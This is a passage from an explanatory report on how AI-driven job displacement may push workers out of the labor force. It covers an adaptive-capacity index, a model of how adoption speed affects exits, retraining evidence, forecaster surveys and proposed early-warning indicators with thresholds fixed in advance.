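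Past evidence on young people entering the workforce is fairly encouraging. After telephone companies automated their switchboards, young women found other work. In places exposed to Chinese imports, most of the new jobs went to people who had been children when the shock began. But both groups entered occupations that the shock had not affected. Many of the jobs a graduate might take instead of programming, such as market research or financial analysis, are also exposed to AI.

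In the trade study, workers' losses depended far more on how long they had been with their employer than on their age. Workers with less than five years at their firm lost about a full year's pay over the 16 years, while those who had been there longer lost about an eighth of a year's pay. This is another reason not to assume that their degrees protect young graduates, although the study covered only people who already had jobs.

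### The six million who would struggle most

Averages for exposed workers also hide a large group who do look like the casualties of earlier shocks. To find them, Manning and Aguirre built an index of "adaptive capacity", or how well the people in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It covers 356 occupations with about 96% of US workers, and has four parts:

- savings, counting money that people could spend quickly, minus unsecured debts, and leaving out homes and cars
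- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- how many jobs there are per square mile where the workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

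Occupations with more AI exposure tend to score higher on workers' capacity to adapt (a correlation of 0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Marketing managers and web designers score near the top. But 6.1 million of these highly exposed workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. About two-thirds of them are general office clerks (2.5 million) or secretaries and administrative assistants outside medical, legal and executive offices (1.7 million). *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research for the Brookings Institution, reports that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

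This group is also spread evenly, making up 3.1% to 5.2% of workers in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The share is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. It is only 2.9% in San Jose, which tops the Tufts ranking. The two results are compatible because a city can have many jobs at risk but few workers who would find it hard to recover.

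Raising the cutoff from 25 to 30 would increase the total from 6.1 million to about 7.4 million. Dana's occupation, insurance claims clerk, scores 30 and so falls just outside the bottom quarter, as do receptionists. The index also scores occupations rather than individuals, so Dana, at 58, gets the same score as a 30-year-old at the next desk despite probably being in a weaker position.

Manning and Aguirre also did not set the index's weights by checking which workers had recovered from past layoffs. Savings are the most doubtful component for forecasting detachment. They make job loss less painful, but they also allow a 60-year-old to stop looking for work. The index is therefore probably a better guide to hardship than to who will leave the labor force. Age, which counts for only a quarter of the score, is a stronger predictor of who will leave.

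### Which findings carry over

The table rates how likely each major finding is to hold for workers displaced by AI. "Likely" means a forecaster should expect the same kind of effect, though not necessarily of the same size. The ratings assume a shock that displaces a few percent of workers while most employers keep hiring.

| Finding from earlier shocks | Transfer to AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers earn less for many years | Likely | It holds across industries, decades and education levels, and AI also makes old skills less valuable |
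| Job loss does more damage in a recession | Likely | It depends on whether other employers are hiring, whatever caused the layoff |
| Older workers are the most likely to leave the labor force | Likely | It was true of telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s and is true of displaced workers today |
| Employers shrink an occupation by hiring fewer young people | Likely | Payroll data already show it in exposed occupations |
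| Life satisfaction falls by more than lost income explains | Likely | Office workers also get status and a sense of purpose from their jobs |
| Well-paid workers recover their lost earnings | Uncertain | They moved to industries that imports didn't affect, but AI affects the same occupation in every industry |
| Few people move away to find work | Uncertain | Graduates move more readily, but other places may have the same problem |
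| Disability claims rise | Uncertain | Evidence for office workers is weak, and US rules turn down people who could still do their old desk job |
| Deaths rise among displaced workers | Uncertain | The best evidence covers men who lost industrial jobs, and the drug supply made some of the effects worse |
| Radical parties gain votes | Uncertain | Graduates in large cities may react differently from voters in factory towns |
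| Better home entertainment keeps some young men out of work | Uncertain | The estimated effect is small and imprecise, and AI companions could have either effect |
| Most of those who leave are men without degrees | Unlikely | AI exposure is highest among graduates, and the most vulnerable group is mostly women in clerical jobs |
| Whole towns stay depressed for decades | Unlikely | Exposure is spread evenly and is highest where there are many graduates |
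| Each point of exposure costs a fixed number of jobs | Unlikely | Import growth and the share of tasks AI could speed up are different quantities, with no way to convert one into the other |

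## How the speed of adoption changes the number who leave work

Those ratings assume a moderate shock. If companies adopt AI very quickly, many people will need new work at the same time, and more of them may give up looking. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) estimates how many more. It is a good example of using detachment data in a forecast, because it starts with an exit rate from the Displaced Worker Survey and calculates how that rate would change if adoption sped up.

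### How a long queue pushes people out

In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of the work people do, and companies have already made 10% of that change. The other 90% displaces 31.5% of the workforce (0.35 × 0.90), however long it takes. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the halfway point:

workers displaced per year = 35% of the workforce × speed × share adopted × share not yet adopted

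At a speed of 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, and displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year (0.35 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5). At a speed of 1, adoption takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75% a year.

Displaced workers need course places, instructors, career advice and time before they can start a different job, and a country can't expand all of these overnight. Levy Yeyati therefore sets a ceiling, *Z*, on how many people can move to new work each year. In the main scenario it is 2.6% of the workforce. If *U* is the share of the workforce waiting, then:

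moves to new work per year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U* ÷ *Z*))

A displaced worker who keeps looking takes nine or ten months on average to find a job when almost nobody else is waiting for one. If the number waiting stayed at 2.6% of the workforce, the average would be 17 months, and at 10.5% it would be four years.

The ceiling on how many workers can move to new work each year matters much more when adoption is fast. Going from 10% to 90% adoption displaces 28% of the workforce whether it takes 14.6 years or 4.4 years. Up to 38% of the workforce could move to new work in 14.6 years, but at most 11.5% could in 4.4 years.

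People in the queue can keep waiting for a job or leave the labor force. The value of waiting is the pay from a future job, which counts for less the longer the person expects to wait. The value of leaving is the free time plus any benefits the person can claim, such as disability insurance or a pension, minus the trouble of applying. A longer queue makes waiting less attractive, so more people leave. Fast adoption also lowers pay in the occupations that take in displaced workers, because so many arrive at once.

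### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI eventually takes over | 35% | Assumption |
| Share of that change already made | 10% | Assumption |
| Ceiling on moves to new work | 2.6% of the workforce a year | Assumption, equal to peak displacement at the slower speed |
| Rate of moving to new work with no queue | 1.26 a year | Records of federally funded training |
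| Share of displaced workers who leave at the slower speed | 8.0% | Displaced Worker Survey, January 2024 |
| Response of exits to the value of waiting | Ten more weeks of unemployment benefits cut the monthly chance of leaving the labor force from 9.3% to 8.8% | Research on benefit extensions in 2007–2011, plus an assumption that a quarter of the effect lasts |

The 8.0% is an input, which the model reproduces by design. Only the exit rate at the faster speed is a prediction.

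Levy Yeyati calculated the 8.0% from a sample of 1,425 displaced workers. The exit rate was 3.95% at ages 20 to 34, 6.41% at 35 to 54, and 18.34% at 55 to 67. Weighting each rate by that group's share of displaced workers gives 7.97%. The average depends heavily on the ages of the people who lose their jobs. Workers aged 55 to 67 were about a fifth of the sample, and if they had been half, the average would have been about 12%.

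A survey that questions each person only once is a weak measure of lasting exit because it can't separate lasting exits from short breaks. Some of the people counted as having left the labor force had found a new job after the layoff and then left it, whereas people in the model leave before finding one. The calculation also omits everyone still looking for work, some of whom will give up later. And it counts people as having left only if they had received unemployment benefits or worked since the layoff, which excludes anyone who immediately stopped looking and never claimed benefits. The true rate of lasting exit could therefore be above or below 8%.

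Records that follow the same people for years are better evidence. The Norwegian bankruptcy study's estimates after four years were 9 percentage points for men and 12 for women, so 8% seems about right, though perhaps a little low.

### From 8% to 26%

Cutting the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave work from 8.0% to 26.0%. Multiplying by 31.5% converts these figures into shares of the whole workforce. The table also shows results for a ceiling half as high.

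| | 14.6-year transition | 4.4-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displaced workers who leave | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Share of the workforce who leave | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Number of people, in a US labor force of 171 million | 4.3 million | 14.0 million |
| Share of displaced workers who leave, half the capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| Share of the workforce who leave, half the capacity | 7.7% | 14.3% |

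Halving the capacity to return people to work during a slow transition does almost as much damage as speeding up the transition. This capacity is also the least certain number in the model, because nobody has measured it. A capacity of 2.6% means about 4.5 million Americans a year, while the main federal program trained 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 program year. But the capacity is meant to cover every route back to work, including ordinary job search, and about 5 million Americans moved from outside the labor force into a job in October 2026 alone. The real capacity may be far above 2.6% for people who can do the available jobs and far below it for people who need a new occupation.

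The assumption that AI takes over 35% of work is also a guess, and it strongly affects whether fast adoption is worthwhile. A faster transition brings the gains from AI sooner, but more people leave work and others wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that AI would eventually have to raise labor productivity by 7.2% for the gains to outweigh these losses, or by 12.0% if the free time of people who leave is given no value. The 7.2% falls to 3.8% if AI takes over 25% of work, and rises to 9.9% if it takes over 45%. Projections from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply a gain of 4% to 9%, so fast adoption may or may not be worthwhile.

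The model probably understates how readily older people leave work, because in the model waiting doesn't use up any of a worker's career. Dana, the displaced claims processor, is 58, so a four-year queue would take up nearly half the time Dana has left before turning 67.

### Why companies may automate too fast

A company that replaces its staff has little reason to consider how long the queue is. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs that worker the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs everyone else in the queue 1.29 years. Displacing the same worker five years later would cost the others only 0.46 years.

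Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Displaced workers earn least in the first years after automation, and many can't borrow against the higher pay they expect later. Companies ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In a model fitted to US wages since 1980, the best policy slows automation so that it reaches its halfway point after 22 years instead of 16. The government does this with a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, peaks after a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25.

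Slowing automation has a modest benefit. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption and others lose a little, for an overall gain of 0.20%. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the details of the model. They also found that slowing automation helps more when wages in the affected occupations fall behind faster, as they might with AI. The model can't forecast detachment because it assumes that every spell out of work eventually ends.

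Past automation was slow enough for many workers to change jobs. According to *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), it spread over about four decades, and movement between jobs absorbed roughly two-thirds of the change in demand for workers. Rapid adoption of AI would leave less time for such moves, so wages would absorb more of the change.

### What retraining has achieved

Better retraining could shorten the queue, but the American record is mixed. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied about 23 million records from the main federal program. Only about 5% of participants received any training, and most of the others got help such as job matching or career advice. Among participants with adequate records, 45% returned to their previous industry and 27% to the same occupation.

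About three-quarters of the people who received training earned more afterward. But many had enrolled after an unusually bad spell, so their pay would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work, and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work. These results are probably too favorable, because the analysis leaves out people who found no job. Apprentices did best, but apprenticeships make up only about 2% of the program's training. Jacobs and Canedy also cite earlier randomized trials of government training that found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings.

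Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, are more optimistic. They compared people who trained through the same program with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations. The people who trained may have been more determined than the comparison group in ways the records don't show.

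The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job is, and a job can be less routine yet more exposed to AI. Timing is a bigger worry for a forecaster. In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains from training came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of workers. Training may therefore help least when AI is displacing the most people.

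### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast the labor force participation rate. Everyone gave one forecast based on their own expectations and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

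| Median forecast of the participation rate | 2030, as expected | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, as expected | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

With slow progress, economists expected labor-force participation of 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050. The 2050 figure is 4.2 percentage points higher than with rapid progress, a difference of about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most people without work would be outside the labor force.

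The share of the decline attributed to AI depends on which projection is used for comparison. The Congressional Budget Office projects a participation rate of about 62% in 2050, while economists expect about 59% even if AI progresses slowly. Participation in the rapid scenario would be about 7 points below the official projection, but 4.2 points below the economists' slow-progress forecast. The rate had already fallen from 62.6% in January 2025, when the forecasts' baseline was set, to 61.9% in October 2026, but more than half of that drop came from the correction to the population estimates.

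The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives economists' 80% range for 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. On average they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but the survey closed in February 2026, so that figure doesn't reflect later progress.

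Levy Yeyati's model gives a similar number, with 9.7 million more people leaving work in the fast transition than in the slow one. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the model changes only the speed of adoption, while the survey's scenarios change what AI can do. The model also counts everyone who ever leaves, including many who left in their late fifties around 2030 and would have retired by 2050 anyway.

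If AI progresses rapidly, economists expected retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years to raise labor-force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI was advancing.

### If AI does most work better than people

Even the rapid scenario describes only what AI could do, not how widely employers would use it. If they used it for most work, past exit rates could not predict how many people would leave work, because the displaced workers in past studies could look for jobs unaffected by the shock. Levy Yeyati's model also assumes that such jobs exist, since it has AI never automating the occupations that take in displaced workers, which make up 65% of the economy.

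If AI could also do those jobs, people would have little reason to wait for them. The model's exit rate would then not be meaningful, because the model lets people leave only when a chance to do so comes up, on average about once every three and a half years. Even if there were no jobs at all, only about a quarter of those waiting could leave in a year.

Pay could also fall far below the range that economists have studied. Suppose AI can do the work a bookkeeper does in an hour for $2. Employers might still hire bookkeepers, but none would pay them much more than $2 an hour. The model's estimate of how readily people leave work is based on their response to ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits, which is very weak evidence of how they would respond to losing nearly all their earning power.

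The participation rate would become hard to interpret. If benefits required people to keep applying for jobs, participation could stay high while hardly anyone worked. If the government paid everyone an income without conditions, most might stop looking, and the same lack of jobs would appear as a mass exit from the labor force. The employment-population ratio would be a better measure.

Models of near-full automation don't solve this problem. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, offers two extreme cases, in which displaced workers either move freely to tasks AI can't yet do or don't move at all. Karger and colleagues cite another model, by the economist Anton Korinek, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. In such an economy, living standards would depend mainly on government payments, so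 a forecaster would do better to compare possible policies than to extrapolate from an exit rate of 8% or 26%.

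## Tracking well-being, meaning and political stability as early warnings

A forecast that 8% to 26% of displaced workers will leave work is too wide for a government to plan much around, so it would help to notice trouble while it is still small. An early-warning indicator is a regularly measured quantity that changes before serious harm occurs and seldom changes otherwise. Most of the monitoring begun since 2025 covers jobs and economic growth, and hardly any covers well-being, meaning or politics.

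### What makes a warning useful

- Lead time is how long before the harm people can read the warning.
- Sensitivity is the share of real troubles that set it off.
- The false-alarm rate is how often it goes off when no trouble is coming.
- Attribution is whether it can separate AI from other causes, such as a recession or a new benefit rule.

An indicator's lead time starts when the figure is published. If a measure of distress rises nine months before people start leaving the labor force but takes six months to publish, a government has three months to act.

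Nobody can yet calculate sensitivity or false-alarm rates for indicators of displacement by AI, because no country has been through it on a large scale. The best substitute is to test a proposed indicator on past shocks. A good indicator would have signaled trouble in furniture towns in the early 2000s but not in similar towns that did fine.

### Why a fairly accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

Suppose a country has 1,000 local labor markets, and 20 of them are heading for a serious rise in detachment (all the numbers in this example are invented). An indicator goes off in 80% of the places heading for trouble and in 10% of the others. That makes 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms are right:

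share of alarms that are right = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.14

The indicator still classifies about 90% of places correctly, but most of its alarms are false because untroubled places outnumber troubled ones 49 to 1.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Troubled places found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 98 | 14% |
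| One indicator with a stricter threshold (50% sensitivity, 2% false alarms) | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| Two unrelated indicators, both required | 13 | 10 | 57% |

Requiring two indicators before issuing a warning works best here, but only if their false alarms have different causes. A recession could trigger both at once, and the second would then add almost no information.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on the response, because sending interviewers to 114 places to find 16 costs much less than paying for an extra year of benefits in all of them.

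### Stanford's tracker and the Federal Reserve's list

The most carefully designed tracker looks for something else. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents the Transformation Tracker, which the lab updates monthly to see whether AI is causing explosive economic growth. Its 12 indicators are:

- growth in output, in labor productivity and in total factor productivity (output that extra labor and capital don't explain)
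- real interest rates
- capital's share of income, and two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain
- three measures of how much of the capital stock is computing equipment, software or research
- energy consumption and electricity generation

None of them covers well-being or politics, and none counts jobs.

The method is still worth copying, because fixed rules determine each rating. The lab fits a trend to each indicator's history up to 2019, then simulates thousands of paths the indicator could have taken afterward if it had stayed around its 2010 level. It rates the evidence "strong" if the past year's average is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations, and "mild" if it falls between the 80th and the 95th. In July 2026 two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

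If all 12 indicators had varied at random and independently of one another, there would be a 46% chance of at least one strong rating, and on average 2.4 indicators would be rated mild or strong. The actual number, six, is well above that average, but several of the indicators overlap, so they are not independent.

Attributing changes to AI is a bigger problem. The lab rates capital's share of income as strong evidence, while noting that the share is only continuing its long upward trend. Because the lab uses the 2010 level as its benchmark, a rise that began before generative AI counts as evidence. That choice may suit a tracker of economic growth, but it would be a mistake in a tracker of well-being. Americans were already socializing less each year, so an indicator of isolation with this kind of benchmark would give a warning whatever AI did.

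In the Federal Reserve research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) arrange public data in the order they expect changes to appear: first AI becomes more capable and cheaper, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and employment change. They compare labor-force participation at ages 20 to 24 with prime-age participation to see whether young people are withdrawing from the labor market rather than moving between jobs. In July 2026, they judged that the economy was still building up AI, with no broad displacement yet.

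In this ordering, AI adoption gives the longest warning of job loss. The Census Bureau asks companies every two weeks whether they use AI. But adoption would also produce many false alarms, since nearly all companies that use AI say their total employment has stayed the same.

### What employers report about layoffs

US law requires larger employers to give notice before a mass layoff, and since 2025 New York has asked them to disclose whether AI is a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice had cited AI in the year after the change. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted in that period.

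These two counts can't both be good measures of displacement. A company may want investors to hear about its use of AI, but has little to gain from telling a labor department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The rise in Challenger's count could mean that AI is displacing more people, or that AI has become a more acceptable explanation for cuts companies would have made anyway.

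The cuts blamed on AI are also less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges, which total about 20 million over 11 months at June's rate. And layoff notices don't include jobs that employers never fill, although payroll data suggest that unfilled jobs are AI's main effect on young workers so far.

### Bills and directives

In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, the research organization GovAI counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. GovAI treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget that calls on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including lost and new jobs. Nine senators from both parties followed up with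 a letter that spring.

| Measure | What it adds or would add | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget directive | Tracking of AI's economic effects by the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Adopted for 2026 |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | Regular analysis of AI adoption, displacement and wages | Labor Department still planning it in August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports of AI-related layoffs from companies and federal agencies | Senate bill of 2025 and House bill of June 2026, not passed by December 2026 |
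| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Survey questions on AI at work, data on moves between affected jobs, disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Senate bill of December 2025, hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | New federal data on AI and jobs | Referred to a Senate committee in 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Notice when AI causes a mass layoff, and a quarterly state summary | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
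| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices that address whether AI played a part | In effect since October 2026 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports on AI from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed June 2026, awaiting the governor's signature in late August |

Information on the status of New York's act comes from The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the Workforce Transparency Act. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

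The PREPARE Act would help forecasting the most, because it would track how people move between jobs that AI affects. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at the act's hearing, the researcher Carol Rogers asked Congress to set standard definitions so that counts of AI's effects could be compared. The conflicting numbers from New York and Challenger show why that matters. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a proposal for the National Science Foundation to spend $6 million over five years on prizes for accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on work. The prizes would show which indicators help people predict those effects.

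These measures are about jobs, skills and training, and none of their main provisions would have the government ask displaced workers how their lives are going.

### What federal data leave out

Response rates are falling for the surveys that an early warning would rely on. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) reports that they have fallen for years in all of the Census Bureau's household surveys. Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* reports the same for the monthly payroll survey in the 2020s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics will make changes in the labor market harder to interpret in time. Newsroom America also reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics is switching its state figures on job openings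 and turnover from monthly to annual.

Low response does the most harm if people who have given up on work are also less willing to talk to an interviewer. Suppose 11% of prime-age men are outside the labor force, and half of them respond, compared with 70% of other men (both response rates are invented). The survey would find only 8% outside the labor force. The Census Bureau adjusts for age, sex and race, but that doesn't help if men of the same age and race differ in their willingness to answer. Detachment could even appear to fall because detached men had stopped responding.

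Detailed data are rarely timely. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, written for the research group Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) reviews the main data sources. Figures on claims for unemployment benefits come out weekly, but in some years most unemployed people don't file a claim. Wage records, which employers send to the states every quarter, cover nearly all employees and let researchers follow a person from job to job, but they take four to six months to reach researchers. Tax data, which include independent contractors, take a year or more.

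Most states' wage records also list a worker's employer but not the worker's occupation. If a hospital drops ten billing clerks and hires ten nurses, the records show the same number of hospital workers. The Census Bureau's survey on companies' use of AI doesn't fill the gap, because nobody has linked its answers to the wage records, although the bureau holds both. Exposure scores have weaknesses too. They rely on a federal database of job tasks in which, Beech notes, the average occupation's entry comes from only 71 responses, and some data date from 2006.

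Adding occupation to wage records seems the most valuable single fix. The Foundation for American Innovation says this would take only a few extra fields on a form employers already submit, and would give far larger samples than any survey. Some states have begun to do this. The foundation also wants three monthly questions on AI use in the CPS, and more questions in a federal survey that will start following a new group of young people in 2027. That survey could eventually show what happens to people who never get hired, but too late to serve as a warning.

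EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that a task force organized by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project called in December 2026 for action on labor data and other matters, ideally within 12 to 24 months. A new series that started in 2028 would have no earlier years for comparison, so it is worth starting even an imperfect series now.

### Eight candidates

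The table lists indicators that could show harm to displaced workers or to politics. The order in which they are likely to move is a judgment based on earlier shocks, and nobody has tested it for AI.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Publication lag | Likely order of movement | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from unemployment to nonparticipation | Current Population Survey | Monthly | Weeks | Early, within months of job losses | Sampling error, retirement |
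| Life satisfaction and sense of purpose | Gallup polls, official surveys in Britain | Yearly or more often | Weeks to months | Early, perhaps before job losses if people fear them | News and politics |
| Time spent alone | American Time Use Survey | Yearly | 6 to 18 months | Early, but visible late | Long decline in socializing |
| Overdose and suicide deaths | Provisional death records | Monthly | About four months, longer for suicides | Within a year or so of job losses | Drug supply |
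| Trust in government | Polls and academic surveys | Twice a year to every two years | Weeks to months | As unemployment rises | Which party is in power |
| Disability applications | Social Security Administration | Monthly | Weeks | One or more years after job losses | Rule changes, expected waiting times |
| Support for political violence | Academic and nonprofit polls | Irregular | Weeks to months | Unknown | Question wording, careless answers |
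| Protest | Counts from news reports | Weekly or monthly | Days to weeks | Unpredictable, sometimes before job losses | Elections and other disputes |

National averages would hide most of the harm. If AI put a million more Americans out of work, and each lost 2.5 points of life satisfaction (the gap between employed and unemployed people in the German study), the average for all adults would fall by about 0.01 points. National death totals would also hide the harm. If 1.1 million people a year lost their jobs and their risk of dying doubled from 3 to 6 in 1,000, about 3,300 more people would die, or roughly 0.1% of all American deaths.

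Trust reacts too weakly to unemployment to be a good early warning. A typical poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, could easily miss the 1.5-point fall that came with a 5-point rise in unemployment in European regions.

Surveys on political violence have two base-rate problems. If 10% of respondents click at random and half of the possible answers count as support, 5% will appear to support violence even if nobody does. Most people who sincerely say violence is justified will also never commit any, so an increase in such answers is weak evidence about the number of attacks.

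Protest can be a sign of anger about AI, as when taxi drivers in Wuhan objected to driverless cars. But people protest about what they expect as well as what has happened. Well-organized groups also protest more readily than scattered office clerks, so the clerks most at risk from AI might never appear in a count of protests.

### A small set with thresholds fixed in advance

Three of these quantities would make reasonable alarms:

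- the share of unemployed people who stop looking for work each month, by the AI exposure of their last job and by age
- the share of people in their early twenties who are neither working nor studying, by education and place
- the gap in life satisfaction and sense of purpose between people with and without jobs, by age and last occupation

Trust in government is also worth tracking each year, with several surveys pooled so that regions can be compared. Disability applications and deaths are better for checking how bad the harm has become than for warning of it. Time-use data are too sparse and arrive too late, and polls on violence and protest counts are too hard to interpret.

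The second alarm covers people who never got a first job. They have no last occupation, so statisticians would have to sort them by education or field of study. For everyone else, an official list of occupations by AI exposure could keep researchers from picking whichever measure gives the most striking result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) could be a starting point.

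No regular US survey of the necessary size collects the third. The cheapest way to get it would be to add two questions to a household's last CPS interview, one on life satisfaction and one on whether the person finds what they do worthwhile. One member of a household can report everyone's employment, but people would have to answer these questions themselves. About 7,500 households a month reach that interview. Even if the unemployed were split into four groups by AI exposure, three months of answers would give each group's average to within roughly 0.3 points, before allowing for refusals, which is precise enough to track a gap of 2.5 points.

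Breaking the data down too far creates false alarms. Four levels of exposure, three age groups and 50 states make 600 combinations. If each has a 5% chance of crossing the alarm threshold by chance alone, there will be about 30 false alarms in every round. The samples are also too small. Even if every household answered, the CPS would reach about 60 unemployed people per state each month, and the share leaving the labor force would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It makes more sense to check exposure and age nationally each quarter, and to compare places once a year using wage records and several years of survey data.

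The threshold should apply to the gap between groups rather than the national level. As an invented example, suppose unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have usually been 4 percentage points less likely to leave the labor force in a given month than those from the least exposed, and the six-month average of this gap almost never fell below 2 points before ChatGPT's release. The alarm would go off when the average fell below 2 points. A recession that raised exits equally in both groups would not set it off. But exposed occupations also differ in pay, education and sensitivity to interest rates, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate and would not prove that AI was responsible.

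Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents people from choosing one after seeing the data that supports what they already believed. It can also make the response automatic. For example, an October 2026 Senate bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

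An automatic rule like this is a good idea, but the unemployment rate is the wrong indicator because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. From October's levels, about 7.4 million more people would have to lose their jobs and stay unemployed before the longer benefits began. If a quarter of those who lost jobs stopped looking, the number of job losses needed would rise to 9.6 million. Greater detachment would therefore delay help. A trigger based on the prime-age employment-population ratio would avoid this problem.

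### The case against a single index

Averaging the indicators into one score could hide a decline in well-being. A single score is easier to report, and averaging reduces noise when all the parts measure the same thing, but these indicators measure different things. Suppose that in one year exits from the labor force worsen by 2 standard deviations, life satisfaction worsens by 1, and overdose deaths improve by 3 because the drug supply has become less deadly. The average change is zero, even though many people stopped working and became less happy. Such offsetting changes could easily happen, since the overall death rate also fell during the Great Recession.

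The weights would also be arbitrary, because nobody has a principled way to say how many points of trust equal one suicide. The data arrive with different lags, so one month's index would combine that month's labor flows with the previous year's time diaries. If the index rose, a government would still have to look at the separate parts to decide whether people needed jobs, money or medical care. The Stanford lab rates each of its indicators separately, and a tracker of well-being should do the same.

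### Reading too much into early movements

The first large movement in any of these series will probably mean less than it seems to. The sharp drop in prime-age participation in June 2026, for instance, did not continue in July. Waiting for a change to last two or three consecutive quarters would avoid many false alarms but shorten the warning. The delay matters less if the first response is cheap, such as interviewing more people in the affected group.

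Extreme readings also tend to be followed by milder ones, because they were extreme partly by chance. If a government sends aid to the ten places with the worst figures, most will look better a year later even if the aid did nothing. Choosing at random which flagged places get aid first would show whether the aid works.

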